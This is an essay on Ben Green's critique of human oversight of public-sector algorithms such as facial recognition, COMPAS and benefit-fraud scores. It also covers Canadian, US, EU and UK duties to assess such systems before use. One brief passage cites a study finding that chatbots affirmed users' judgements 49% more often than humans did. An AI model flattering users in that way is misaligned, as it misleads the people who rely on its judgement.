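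With a system that inaccurate, even very good detectives would make many wrongful arrests. Of every 100 matches, 4 would be right and 96 wrong. Detectives who accepted all the right matches and rejected 95% of the wrong ones would still accept about five wrong ones, so more than half the people they arrested would be innocent. To cut that share to one in ten, they would have to reject about 99.5% of the wrong matches. The detectives were responsible for checking this match, but the people who bought the software had made checking matches that difficult.

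Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, calls a person in the detectives' position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, when an automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame, even if they had little control over what went wrong. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Green cites Elish's work as evidence that this pattern is old, and compares it with the habit of blaming drivers for car crashes when carmakers and traffic engineers helped create dangerous conditions.

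A benefits official who has to sign most claims without reading them could easily end up in the same position. If a claim is wrongly refused, the file will contain the official's signature but probably nothing about the caseload. The manager who set the caseload can truthfully say that the official approved the refusal.

Some reviewers do deserve the blame, however. An official who wrongly rejected a claim despite having half an hour to review it, a dismissal letter that contradicted the tax record and full authority to grant the claim is responsible for that mistake. To decide whether a reviewer is to blame, an investigation would have to establish what they could have seen and changed, and who decided how much time and information they got.

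Blame can also shift from the human to the algorithm, as may have happened with the Kentucky judges in Albright's research. Green cites research showing that automation can weaken operators' sense of responsibility. A claimant might then find that the official blames the software, the manager blames the official, and the vendor blames them both.

The Detroit case does not fit the theory perfectly, because the commanding officer faced discipline as well as the detective. Some of the responsibility went up a level, but it did not reach the chief or the companies. Green also chose the case because it illustrates the argument, and a single case can't show how often agencies blame their reviewers, or whether the chief would have accepted responsibility if no detective had been involved.

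### Testing the effect on trust and blame

Green supports the argument mainly with policy documents and individual cases. Green also cites research on public attitudes, including 2018 work by Min Kyung Lee and by Reuben Binns and colleagues. This research suggests that people consider decisions by algorithms less trustworthy and less fair than human ones, and find being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanising. A promise of human review could therefore plausibly reassure them, but comparing an algorithm with a human can't show how people react to an algorithm with a human reviewer.

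An experiment could test this by describing the same benefit algorithm to three randomly chosen groups and telling all of them that it wrongly refuses one claim in ten. The first group would hear nothing about review. The second would learn that an official checks every refusal, and the third would also learn that officials catch only a tenth of the wrong ones. If support for the algorithm was higher in the second group than in the other two, people probably found review reassuring because they wrongly assumed it would work. If support was just as high in the third group, people might value human involvement for reasons other than catching errors.

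To test whether an official's signature shifts blame away from the head of an agency, researchers could describe the same wrongful refusal to two groups and tell only one that an official had signed it. Both groups would rate the head's responsibility from 0 to 10. If the average was 8 without the signature and 5 with it, the signature would have protected the head. An average of 8 in both groups would mean that people blamed the official in addition to the head, not instead. Separate ratings would work better than asking participants to divide 100 points of blame among everyone involved, because adding an official to the list would almost automatically take points from the head.

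Even a clear result would show only what people think after reading a short description. Disciplinary records and court judgments would be better evidence of who is held responsible for an error in practice.

### Would agencies have adopted the algorithms anyway?

The Loomis case is the best evidence that the promise of human review protected a flawed algorithm that would have been less likely to survive without it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court warned that making the COMPAS score the determinative factor in sentencing would raise due process problems, and Chief Justice Roggensack wrote that relying on the score would violate due process. If judges had lacked discretion, the court would probably have barred COMPAS from sentencing.

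But Wisconsin's corrections department had chosen COMPAS as its statewide tool in 2012, four years before the ruling. Judges' discretion therefore helps to explain why courts could keep using the score, but it doesn't explain why the state adopted it. Green reports that Detroit's police department went ahead despite opposition, so the promise of a human investigation doesn't seem to have won the critics over.

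An agency may not need to promise human review in order to automate decisions. In Brazil, the social security agency (INSS) automates refusals under a law that no longer guarantees a human reviewer. A government that could not use human review to reassure people might abandon or improve an algorithm, but it might also change the law and automate the decisions openly.

People can be better off even when a false promise of effective review gets an algorithm adopted. In the earlier examples, officials deciding alone were wrong in 200 of 1,000 cases, the algorithm alone in 100, and the algorithm with poor reviewers in 140. If the promise persuaded critics to let the reviewed algorithm replace the officials, it led to 60 fewer wrong decisions, even though the reviewers made the algorithm's results worse. If the officials had been wrong in only 80 cases, the same promise would have led to 60 more.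 An agency can find out which case applies by measuring its officials' error rate before it adopts the algorithm, but it will feel less pressure to do so if its critics already trust the reviewers.

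## Reasons for a human decision other than catching errors

Suppose a city pays a housing benefit to people on low incomes who have lived there continuously for the past twelve months. In April a burst pipe floods a tenant's flat, and the city puts him up for five weeks in a hotel just outside its boundary. The population register records that he moved away and came back. When he applies for the benefit in September, the software rejects his claim because he has been back for less than twelve months.

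The software was correct to refuse this claim, since the register is accurate and the software applied the rule correctly. In the formula for the error rate after review, an official's decision to grant the claim would count as a wrongful override. Yet many people would still want a person to look at the refusal again. If human decisions have value apart from accuracy, a case like this should show it.

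### Circumstances that nobody planned for

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argued that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Fixed rules can't do that because they are written in advance for a whole class of people, and machine learning generalises from past cases. Suppose a city pays a benefit only to people who have lived there for twelve months, and a man falls short because the city moved him out during a flood. The past cases may not include anyone in his position, but an official can ask what the twelve-month rule is for. If its aim is to stop people moving to the city to collect the benefit, that aim gives no reason to refuse him.

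In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the American law professor Aziz Huq (2020) replies that benefit laws often settle in advance which facts count. The flood isn't one of those facts, so an official who heard about it would also have to refuse the tenant.

Which of them is right about the tenant depends on the city's law. If twelve months' residence is an absolute condition, Huq is right, and an official who grants the claim anyway is overruling the legislature. But if the law also lets officials waive the condition in cases of hardship, software that only counts months has applied only part of the law. Huq accepts that machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component, and deciding what counts as hardship surely has one. Green treats the two positions as compatible, arguing that people may not need a general right to a human decision, but that individual justice requires human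 judgement where a decision involves ethics and context.

That judgement can also make decisions less consistent. Huq gives the example of US federal sentencing, where the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005. Differences between judges then rose sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions, and some studies found that racial disparities grew as well. Something similar could happen in the city. If the flood displaced 30 tenants in the same way, and four officials in ten would accept this as hardship, about 12 tenants would get the benefit and the other 18 would not.

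### Dignity and being heard

Some legal scholars object to automated decisions about people even when the results are good. They argue that letting a computer decide reduces a person to an object, or to what Lee Bygrave called a "data shadow". In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) distinguish a strong and a weak form of this argument. In the strong form, a human decision shows respect simply because a human made it. In the weak form, the human matters because of what they do, such as listening to a person explain unusual circumstances or letting them challenge the result.

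The strong form of the dignity argument is hard to apply to ordinary benefit administration. The tenant never meets whoever decides his claim, and the letter he receives could read the same whether a person or a machine decided it. Huq adds that meeting an official can be worse than not meeting one. A stranger at an agency that handles claims in bulk may size up the claimant in minutes, discuss the claimant's failings or simply dislike them, whereas a machine doesn't judge anyone. Huq offers this as a plausible guess rather than a finding, and the research Green cites suggests that many people find it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. Huq's point is still enough to show that dignity doesn't automatically favour a human decision.

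The tenant's complaint is that nobody gave him a chance to mention the flood, and the weak form fits that much better. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, alongside rules that govern whole systems. To use such a right, the tenant would need reasons for the refusal, and then a response to his own reasons. Huq points out that governments make many decisions without giving reasons, and that software already contains some reasons because people chose its data and goals. That works for ordinary claims, but the people who designed the residence check never thought about tenants whom the city had rehoused, so their reasons can't answer this tenant's objection.

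Huq also doubts that the right people would appeal. Money and education may be better predictors of who complains than the strength of the case, and officials can't easily tell true stories from invented ones. A benefit paid to someone who doesn't qualify may leave less for someone who does. These are good reasons not to rely on appeals alone, though the city could easily check this particular story, since it paid for the hotel.

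Being heard may matter more to people than who decides. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI contributed to it. But their view depended far more on whether the data had been gathered specifically for that decision or compiled by a third party. Asking the tenant on the claim form why he moved might therefore matter more to him than having an official read the same register entry as the software.

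### An official who has to answer for the decision

Taking unforeseen facts into account may no longer require a human. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada to use generative AI in disputes over unemployment benefits. The AI would analyse hearing transcripts and documents and recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. A human referee would sign the ruling if they agreed and revise it if they didn't. A program like this could account for a flood that software counting months would ignore, and might write a fuller answer than a busy official. That still leaves open who should decide how much such facts matter.

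Having a human decide also makes someone responsible for the decision. A claimant can ask a named official to explain it, and a court or manager can hold that official to account. Crootof and colleagues think using a human for this purpose is legitimate if the official has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. An official without these merely takes the blame. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that UK and EU law should assign responsibility according to what each arrangement of human and machine can achieve.

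Nevada planned to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee might be able to check a simple case in that time, but would probably have to trust the draft in a difficult one.

Green's objection to human oversight also applies here. Policymakers invoke human rights and dignity to justify it, but rarely cite evidence that it advances either. A referee who simply defers to the AI's draft hasn't weighed the claimant's circumstances or listened to their side. That referee can't give reasons beyond the ones the AI supplied, and adds only a name to the decision. So an agency can't excuse reviewers who rubber-stamp refusals by saying they serve a purpose other than accuracy.

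### What the human is there to do

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a human might fill, and one person can fill several at once. The last column of the table gives examples of how an agency might test each role, which do not come from their article.

| Role | What the person is there for | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fixing errors and bias, adjusting for unusual circumstances | Errors corrected compared with errors created |
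| Resilience | Taking over or stopping the system when it fails | A drill with a simulated breakdown |
| Justificatory | Giving reasons for the decision | Whether claimants know what they could dispute |
| Dignitary | Protecting the dignity of the person affected | Interviews with claimants |
| Accountability | Taking responsibility | Whether the official had the power, information and time to decide |
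| Stand-in | Showing that somebody has done something about automation | Presence is enough |
| Friction | Slowing the process down | Time between the output and its effect |
| "Warm body" | Keeping a human in work | Number of jobs kept |
| Interface | Helping people use the system | Whether claimants complete their claims correctly |

Suppose an official reviews 1,000 refusals, corrects 5 errors and creates 8 new ones, but also gives every claimant a clear explanation and a phone number. The review fails as a way of correcting errors, but it may succeed as a way of giving reasons. If a law requires "human review" without specifying its purpose, nobody can judge whether the official has fulfilled it.

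The role also determines what powers the official needs. An official who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while one who explains decisions needs to understand how the system reached them but, according to Crootof and colleagues, doesn't need the power to change them. An explanation from someone without that power would be of limited use to the tenant unless they could pass his case to someone who had it.

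How well human review worked at Michigan's unemployment agency depends on what the reviewer's job was. The agency's MIDAS system accused people of benefit fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a human had reviewed. If the reviewer's job was to correct errors, that is a large improvement, though the reviewed cases may have differed from the others, and 44% is still far too high. If the job was to explain the accusation to the person accused, the error rates don't show whether anyone did it. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a human in every finding of fraud.

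Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state the human reviewer's role, or at least to require the organisations that build or use a system to state it. An organisation that defends its answer well could face lighter scrutiny, and one that refuses to answer could face fines. They also warn that answers may be false, because a profession that wants to protect its jobs will say that its members catch errors. The agency should have to answer before it starts using the system. Otherwise, an agency whose reviewers turned out to be bad at catching errors could claim that they had been there to protect dignity all along.

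### When a decision needs a person

Not every automated decision needs a human in any of these roles. In *“Falhas de IA” e a Intervenção Humana em Decisões Automatizadas*, Wimmer and Doneda (2021) ask when a decision needs human intervention to be legitimate. They argue that accuracy alone isn't enough, because an AI system can fail in two ways. It may have bad data or faulty programming, or the decision may depend on values and perceptions inaccessible to a machine. In the second case, involving a human can be an ethical requirement in itself, even if the system's error rate is acceptable.

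They would therefore look at both the effects of a decision and its nature. The effects include any damage to fundamental rights, the risk of discrimination, and whether the harm is reversible. The nature of the decision matters most where right and wrong are subjective. The GDPR and Brazil's LGPD focus mainly on effects. Wimmer and Doneda note that the paragraph on human review that Brazil's president vetoed in 2019 relied on business criteria, such as an organisation's size, and so had moved away from protecting individual autonomy.

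Some features of a system can reduce the need for a human. Wimmer and Doneda name transparency, a low impact on fundamental rights, and the chance for the people affected to influence how the system works. If these are strong enough, a lighter form of human involvement may suffice.

For the tenant, these considerations conflict. The software is simple and easy to explain, which counts against requiring a human. But he could lose his home while he waits for a review, and no later decision would fully undo an eviction. Counting months requires no moral judgement, but deciding whether a flood should excuse a gap does. Wimmer and Doneda don't give weights that would settle the matter. A reasonable way to apply their account would be to let the software grant claims on its own and have an official review a refusal before it takes effect if the claimant reports something unusual. That would cost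 far less than having a human decide every case.

### The people around the reviewer

Even a careful official will struggle to handle an unforeseen case alone. *Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) argues that oversight depends less on one person's relationship with a machine than on officials' relationships with their colleagues, with developers and with the people they decide about. Professionals develop their expertise by working with others, so an official who stops consulting colleagues may gradually become worse at overseeing the software.

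Banks thinks AI could cause this by making its answers look certain. As evidence, Banks cites a study in which leading chatbots affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than humans did, and users preferred the chatbots that did so. The study is a reason to worry about officials who consult chatbots, but it is weak evidence about software that counts months of residence. Nobody seems to have tested Banks's broader theory on benefit officials.

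But it does help with the tenant. An official who sees one flooded claimant may assume his case is unusual. If she mentions him to a colleague who has seen two others, they may realise that the residence check is catching everyone the city rehoused. They can then ask the developers to find the rest. If the law has a hardship clause, the agency can tell staff to accept emergency rehousing as a reason for a gap, and all 30 tenants will get the benefit instead of about 12.

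This is close to Huq's preference for repairing systems over adding a human to each decision. Huq tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", meaning a decision by a system that has sound data and meets common standards of performance. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public may eventually prefer decisions by AI. But such a right would not by itself help the tenant, because his data were correct and an audit would find that the refusal followed the written rule. Someone first has to notice that the rule produces a result its drafters probably didn't want.

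*The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026) goes further than Huq and concludes that the right in Article 22 of the GDPR has failed to ensure accuracy or protect dignity. Adam-Prassl would replace a general right to a human in each decision with ways to involve people before, after and above it. The tenant may need all three if the twelve-month condition is absolute. The official who hears his case can't grant the benefit, but she can explain the refusal honestly, tell him about any emergency fund, and report the problem to those who can ask the legislature to change the rule. Until it changes, he may still have to find his rent elsewhere.

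## Making agencies justify an algorithm before they use it

An official who hears about the tenant's flood can only work around a rule built into the software long before the tenant applied. Green wants agencies to look for such problems earlier, while they can still decide not to use the algorithm.

The proposal has two stages for high-stakes decisions. First, the agency must write a report explaining why the algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that any planned human oversight will work. Then the public or an elected body must approve the report.

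Green would reverse the usual assumption that officials can catch an algorithm's mistakes. An agency would have to prove that its officials can do so before building the algorithm into their decisions.

### What the report has to show

The agency first checks whether its plan crosses a "red line", meaning a use that no safeguard could make acceptable. Green's examples are facial recognition and predictive policing, which many scholars and campaigners want governments to ban. They object to the surveillance itself, so more accurate software or better reviewers would not resolve their objection. Several American jurisdictions had banned or suspended police use of these tools when Green wrote. Green appeals only to fundamental rights and justice to decide which uses cross a red line, and people disagree about what rights and justice require.

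If no red line applies, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs. It needs little if it only requires predicting a single outcome, but a lot if the agency must weigh that prediction against other goals in cases that nobody could have classified in advance.

The agency must also establish how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness on the task it will do, and outsiders can inspect its code, training data and development process. It must also predict an outcome the agency can measure properly. Officials' trust in the algorithm doesn't show that it is trustworthy, since people often trust bad advice and distrust good advice. The agency needs stronger evidence when the stakes are higher.

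The two factors together determine who may decide:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, alone or with some human supervision | Officials decide, with the algorithm's help only if rigorous research shows a benefit |
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | Officials decide, with the algorithm's help only if rigorous research shows a benefit | Officials decide alone |

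Green warns that too much human involvement could make decisions in the top left cell worse, which fits the formula for the error rate after review. In the two mixed cells, officials decide alone unless the agency has evidence for doing otherwise. The cells are the extremes of a continuous scale, so an agency can't simply look up its answer in the table.

An agency that wants officials to work with an algorithm then has to test how well they do so. It starts with members of the public, whom it can recruit online quickly and cheaply. Their mistakes show where the collaboration fails, and the agency can try remedies on these participants. It then tests the most promising version on practitioners, still in a laboratory. Green accepts that an agency could skip the tests on the public, but expects them to be worthwhile because researchers can recruit far more laypeople than experts.

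The agency may use the algorithm only if these experiments suggest that it improves human decisions and that people can carry out the planned oversight. In its report, the agency must also explain how it will keep monitoring its officials, for example by checking whether they override the algorithm more often for one racial group. Green also wants agencies to watch whether an algorithm weakens officials' sense of responsibility for their decisions.

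### A score that flags benefit claims

Suppose a benefit agency handles 100,000 claims a year, of which 2,000 are fraudulent. Its staff choose 5,000 claims to investigate and find 500 frauds, so they investigate 4,500 people who have done nothing wrong. A company offers the agency a scoring algorithm that would flag 5,000 claims instead. An official would review each flag and could dismiss it before an investigation began. These figures are invented.

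Green's examples of red lines don't include fraud scores, but a score that counted a claimant's nationality against them might well cross one. The need for discretion depends on what the agency does when the score flags a claimant. If it only asks for a recent payslip, choosing whom to ask is close to pure prediction. If it stops the claimant's payments during the investigation, somebody has to weigh the suspicion against the risk that a family can't pay its rent.

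The company's accuracy figures may not help much. Because only 2% of claims are fraudulent, software that flagged nobody would be correct on 98% of them. A score that flagged 5,000 claims and found 750 frauds would be correct on only 94.5%, but would be far more useful. Records of past investigations are also weak evidence, because they cover only the claims that staff chose to investigate.

The agency should therefore investigate some claims chosen at random, but a small random sample of all claims would not show whether the score does better than the agency's staff. In a sample of 2,000 claims, the score would flag about 100, of which perhaps 15 would be fraudulent. The true share of fraud among flagged claims could then plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 23%, and the staff already manage 10%. The agency would learn more by drawing 1,000 claims at random from those the score would flag. If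 150 were fraudulent, the plausible range would be about 13% to 17%, clearly above the staff's 10%. These investigations could replace a fifth of those the agency carries out in a normal year, so it would not have to investigate more people.

The agency can then test its officials on the same 1,000 files, mixed with other claims so that they resemble ordinary work. One group would see the score and another would not. If those who see it dismiss 40% of the wrong flags and 10% of the right ones, a year with 750 right flags and 4,250 wrong ones would leave 675 frauds and 2,550 innocent people under investigation. The agency would find more fraud than it does now while investigating far fewer people.

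If officials instead dismissed 20% of the flags at random, they would drop 850 wrong flags and 150 right ones. By the usual formula, they would have corrected more errors than they created, but only because most flags were wrong. The agency could get the same result by dismissing every fifth flag. When an algorithm is wrong this often, reviewers should have to beat a stricter cut-off that produces the same number of investigations. The first group of officials left 3,225 claims to investigate, so the agency should compare those claims with the 3,225 that scored highest. If the highest-scoring claims contained 600 frauds, the officials' 675 would show skill.

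| Part of the report | Evidence that would pass | Evidence that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Red lines | The law allows the use, and the score ignores nationality and close substitutes for it | The score treats foreign nationality as suspicious |
| Discretion | A flag leads to a request for a document | A flag stops payments automatically, although the law requires officials to consider hardship |
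| Trustworthiness | 150 frauds in 1,000 randomly chosen flags, with similar results for different groups | A vendor's claim of 95% accuracy, with a secret method |
| Officials' review | Officials find more fraud than a stricter cut-off would, with no more investigations | Officials dismiss right and wrong flags equally often |
| Monitoring | Regular checks on a sample of dismissed flags and unflagged claims | A log of how many flags officials dismissed |

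The last row matters because nobody investigates a claim after an official dismisses the flag, so the agency won't learn which dismissals were mistakes unless it checks some of those claims.

### Canada's impact assessments

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* already requires federal departments to complete an impact assessment and publish the results before a system goes into production. The directive is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR. It applies even when an officer makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, so a department can't avoid it by having someone sign. It would also cover the score in the example, because the Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) lists launching an investigation into a person's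 conduct among the decisions the directive covers.

The assessment is a questionnaire that assigns each system to one of four impact levels. Software may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a human must make the final decision at the two higher ones, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) also notes. Level III systems need approval from the deputy head, the department's most senior official, and Level IV systems need approval from the Treasury Board.

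In the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 65 questions about risk are worth up to 169 points, and 41 questions about safeguards are worth up to 75. A department with at least 80% of the safeguard points may deduct 15% from its risk score. For example, a system with 90 risk points (53% of the maximum) would normally be at Level III, but with 60 safeguard points its score falls to 76.5 (45%), which puts it at Level II. The department then no longer needs a human to make the final decision or the deputy head to approve the system.

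Departments fill in the questionnaire themselves, and if they don't know an answer, they must pick the option with the lowest score. On a question about risk, not knowing therefore counts as low risk, whereas Green would count it against the agency.

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes questions close to the ones Green wants agencies to answer, such as whether the department has considered alternatives without automation, whether the system will make assessments that require judgement or discretion, and how badly it could affect people it wrongly includes. The result determines which safeguards a system needs, but it does not rule out using an algorithm for a decision that needs too much discretion.

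The 2023 version of the directive required departments to test the data and the model for bias before launch, but not to show that human review works. At Level IV, it also required recurring training for staff and a way to verify that they had completed it. A department could do all this and still have officers who accepted every wrong recommendation. In its 2024 review, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed that departments record human overrides and use them to identify problems. The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025, and its *Progress on AI in government* lists better testing and monitoring among the improvements. Recording overrides is useful, but a department also has to find out whether they were right, as the bail judges' results showed.

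There is little evidence that departments comply. By 2024, five years after the directive took effect, they had published only 18 impact assessments, according to The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*. Scassa wrote in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that the assessments should be publicly available on the government's open data portal "(and some are)". Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026).

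The government's first register of its AI systems, launched on 28 November 2025, gives a better idea of how much AI departments use. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) counted 409 systems from 42 of the more than 200 departments and agencies. About 86% serve government staff, for example by searching documents or drafting text. Dividing the 18 assessments by the 409 systems would not give a compliance rate, because the figures come from different years and many of the systems make no decisions about people. A compliance rate would require knowing how many systems fall under the directive and how many of those have a published assessment.

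The register also reveals little about human oversight, and the public cannot learn from it whether reviewers catch errors. Das and colleagues found that entries rarely explained how staff learn to interpret a system's outputs or recognise its failures. Many did not mention uncertainty, even for tasks such as classification, where mistakes are inevitable. The researchers studied only the entries, so some departments may train their staff well without mentioning it.

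### The American and European duties

In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The definition covers systems with or without a human overseer. Agencies must test these systems before deployment, assess their impact, monitor them and train the people who operate them. They had a year to put these practices in place. The memorandum also requires suitable human oversight, but it does not require agencies to measure how many errors their reviewers correct or create.

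An agency's chief AI officer can also waive any of the requirements for a particular system. The officer must determine in writing that meeting the requirement would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to the budget office and publish a summary. Some flexibility makes sense, since delaying a working safety system could hurt people. But the official who grants the waiver works for the agency that wants to use the AI, and "critical operations" could include processing a large backlog of benefit claims.

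The EU's AI Act will require many public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. Under Article 27, the body must identify the people likely to be affected and the harms they might suffer, describe how it will carry out human oversight, and set out what it will do if something goes wrong. It must then notify a regulator of the results. A benefit agency could satisfy the oversight requirement by writing that a trained official will check every case the system flags, without providing evidence that the official will notice when a flag is wrong.

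Compliance with this duty can't be measured yet, because the Act's obligations for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III have been postponed to 2 December 2027, according to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| | What an agency must do before use | Must it prove that human review works? | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Publish an impact assessment | Not under the 2023 text | 18 assessments published by 2024 |
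| US federal agencies | Test high-impact AI and assess its impact, unless a waiver applies | No, but they must provide oversight and training | Practices due by April 2026 |
| EU | Assess the effect on fundamental rights | No, but they must describe the oversight | Duty starts in December 2027 |

British guidance comes closer to what Green wants. *Beyond accuracy* examined 37 British and EU documents and found that a UK testing framework recommends checking whether override mechanisms work. The framework also recommends testing the people who use the software, to see whether those without technical training can spot bias, made-up information and irrelevant answers. But these are only recommendations, and the framework's illustrative pass mark is that reviewers find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable, which allows nearly one in five to be unacceptable.

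### The English duty to inquire

English law may already require public authorities to examine an algorithm's reliability, under a rule that comes from a dispute over schools. In the 1970s, the council in Tameside, near Manchester, agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensives, but after an election the new council decided to keep them. The education secretary ordered the new council to carry out the original plan because he doubted that it could select pupils in time, as teachers were threatening not to cooperate. But he had not found out whether the council could manage the selection without the teachers.

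Lord Diplock, one of the judges, thought the minister had not informed himself properly. What lawyers call the *Tameside* duty requires a public authority to ask itself the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information it needs to answer it.

Samiul Huq (not Aziz Huq, who proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision) argues that the duty applies to advisory algorithms. If a recommendation materially influences a decision, the authority should inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the individual case. The more heavily it relies on the system, the more it should find out. This would help people whom the UK's safeguards for automated decisions don't cover because an official was meaningfully involved.

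However, the courts apply the duty leniently and mostly let the authority decide what to investigate and how far to go. In *Plantagenet Alliance*, a 2014 case about where to rebury King Richard III, the court said that an authority does not break the law merely because further inquiries would have been sensible or desirable. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. The missing information must be so important that deciding without it was irrational.

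The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI, and suggests that courts review decisions more closely when a system threatens fundamental rights. Huq thinks the existing test is adequate, because when an authority depends on a system, the system's reliability may become central to a rational decision. The Court of Appeal's 2019 decision in *Balajigari* gives this view some support, since it reaffirmed that the wider an authority's discretion, the more it needs the relevant information.

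Under Huq's argument, a court would probably rule against an agency that relied heavily on a fraud score without asking whether anyone had tested it. But an agency with a vendor's report of 95% accuracy might well win, because the court could find it reasonable to believe the report. The same report would fail Green's test. A court might also accept that the agency had examined the software, even if the agency had never examined its reviewers.

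The duty also has a practical weakness, because a claimant has to learn that the agency used a score and then go to court after the decision. Outside investigations can help by showing what an authority failed to check. For example, Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) includes a section headed "No adequate assessment of the impact on the quality of decision-making". A claimant who could prove that an agency had not adequately assessed the tool used in their own case would have a much stronger argument.

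### Can agencies be trusted to test themselves?

The agency that wants an algorithm would write the report that justifies it. Existing rules have the same weakness. Canadian departments score their own systems and, according to the Government of Canada's peer review guide (2025), also select the experts who review them. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of many high-risk systems assess their own compliance.

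An agency can make an algorithm look more accurate, without lying, by choosing which cases to test it on. *Beyond accuracy* reports an experiment in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sorted 1,200 questions to British prime ministers by topic. In its standard set-up, the model agreed with human coders on 69.6% of the questions. Agreement rose to 79.0% when the researcher kept only the questions on which eight different set-ups gave the same answer, although none of the answers had changed. A benefit agency could do the same by leaving "unclear" claims out of its test.

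The same experiment applied one rule for sending uncertain answers to a reviewer. The rule selected from 0.9% to 41% of the answers, depending on the set-up, though in some set-ups the score behind it may not have measured confidence in the final answer. An agency that tested its reviewers on the 41% could later change a setting and leave them with almost nothing to review.

To make this harder, an agency could publish its pass mark and its rules for excluding cases before it starts. An outside body, such as a national audit office, could choose the test files and keep the correct answers. Green's second stage would expose the report to public criticism, but residents can't object to the omission of cases they don't know about.

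### Will laboratory results hold up in an office?

Officials in an experiment may perform better than they would at work, because they have no backlog and know that someone is watching. They may also perform worse, because they can't phone anyone for the kind of extra information that helped Allegheny County's staff resist faulty scores. The members of the public in the first round differ from officials at work in even more ways.

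Green acknowledges that practitioners' responses depend on local details and change over time, which is why monitoring must continue. But monitoring starts only once the algorithm is affecting people. A limited trial between the laboratory experiments and full use would be sensible. The agency could give the score to a randomly chosen quarter of its offices for six months and compare them with the rest, much as Dane County did with its hearings. The laboratory experiments would then mainly screen out bad designs before they reached any claimants.

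### What testing costs

If 40 officials spent two days each on an experiment, it would take 80 working days, which is modest for an agency that handles 100,000 claims a year. The delay could do more harm. In the successful version of the fraud example, the score and its reviewers reduced the number of innocent people under investigation from 4,500 to 2,550 a year. If testing took six months, about 975 people would face an investigation that the new system would have spared them.

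Skipping the test is also risky. Suppose a bad score would put an extra 1,000 innocent people under investigation each year and the agency would take three years to notice and withdraw it, for a total of 3,000 people. Counting only these investigations, the test is worth the delay if there is more than about a one in four chance that the score is bad. Given how often government algorithms have had high error rates, a chance that high seems a reasonable assumption for a new, untested score, but less so for a small update to a system the agency already monitors well.

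Small agencies would struggle more, because an experiment costs about the same whether an agency handles 100,000 claims or 1,000. They could share results if they used the same software in the same way, but each would still need to check its own reviewers.

### Why should only the algorithm have to prove itself?

Green would keep decisions with officials whenever the evidence is missing and the case falls in one of the table's mixed cells. But benefit agencies don't have to prove that their officials decide well before letting them decide, so this rule could leave officials in charge where an algorithm would do better. Most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than their algorithm, and Brazil's audit court found a higher error rate in staff refusals than in automatic ones.

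There is some reason to be stricter with software. One fault can affect everybody in the same position, as the missing farm-work check did at the INSS, and an agency that has bought a system and cut its staff can't easily reverse the change. But a fault that affects everybody is easier to find and repair than hundreds of unrelated mistakes by individual officials.

Green's experiments would partly correct the imbalance, because an agency can't show that an algorithm improves human decisions without measuring how officials do alone. The Government of Canada's 2025 questionnaire also collects some of this information, by asking how the programme currently performs and whether clients, journalists, auditors or parliamentary committees have raised problems with the existing service. Green also points out that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still make other changes. If the experiments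 show that officials often make mistakes, the agency could give them more time or clearer rules.

But Green's two conditions can conflict. The algorithm has to improve on officials deciding alone, and people have to be able to oversee it. In the earlier example, officials alone made 200 mistakes, the algorithm alone made 100, and the algorithm with poor reviewers made 140. The algorithm therefore meets the first condition but fails the second. Applying the proposal strictly would leave the decisions to the officials, who make the most mistakes.

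If the decision needs little discretion and the law permits full automation, the agency should consider dropping the reviewers and accepting 100 mistakes. If it has to keep them, letting it use the algorithm with reviewers would be better than insisting on both conditions. The agency should then have to state in its report that the reviewers make the results worse, so that it can't later present them as a safeguard or blame them for the algorithm's errors.

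## Requiring public approval before adoption

In the second stage of Green's proposal, the agency publishes its justification and may not use the algorithm until the public or an elected body approves it. If an agency's reviewers made decisions worse, the agency would have to persuade people to accept the algorithm despite this.

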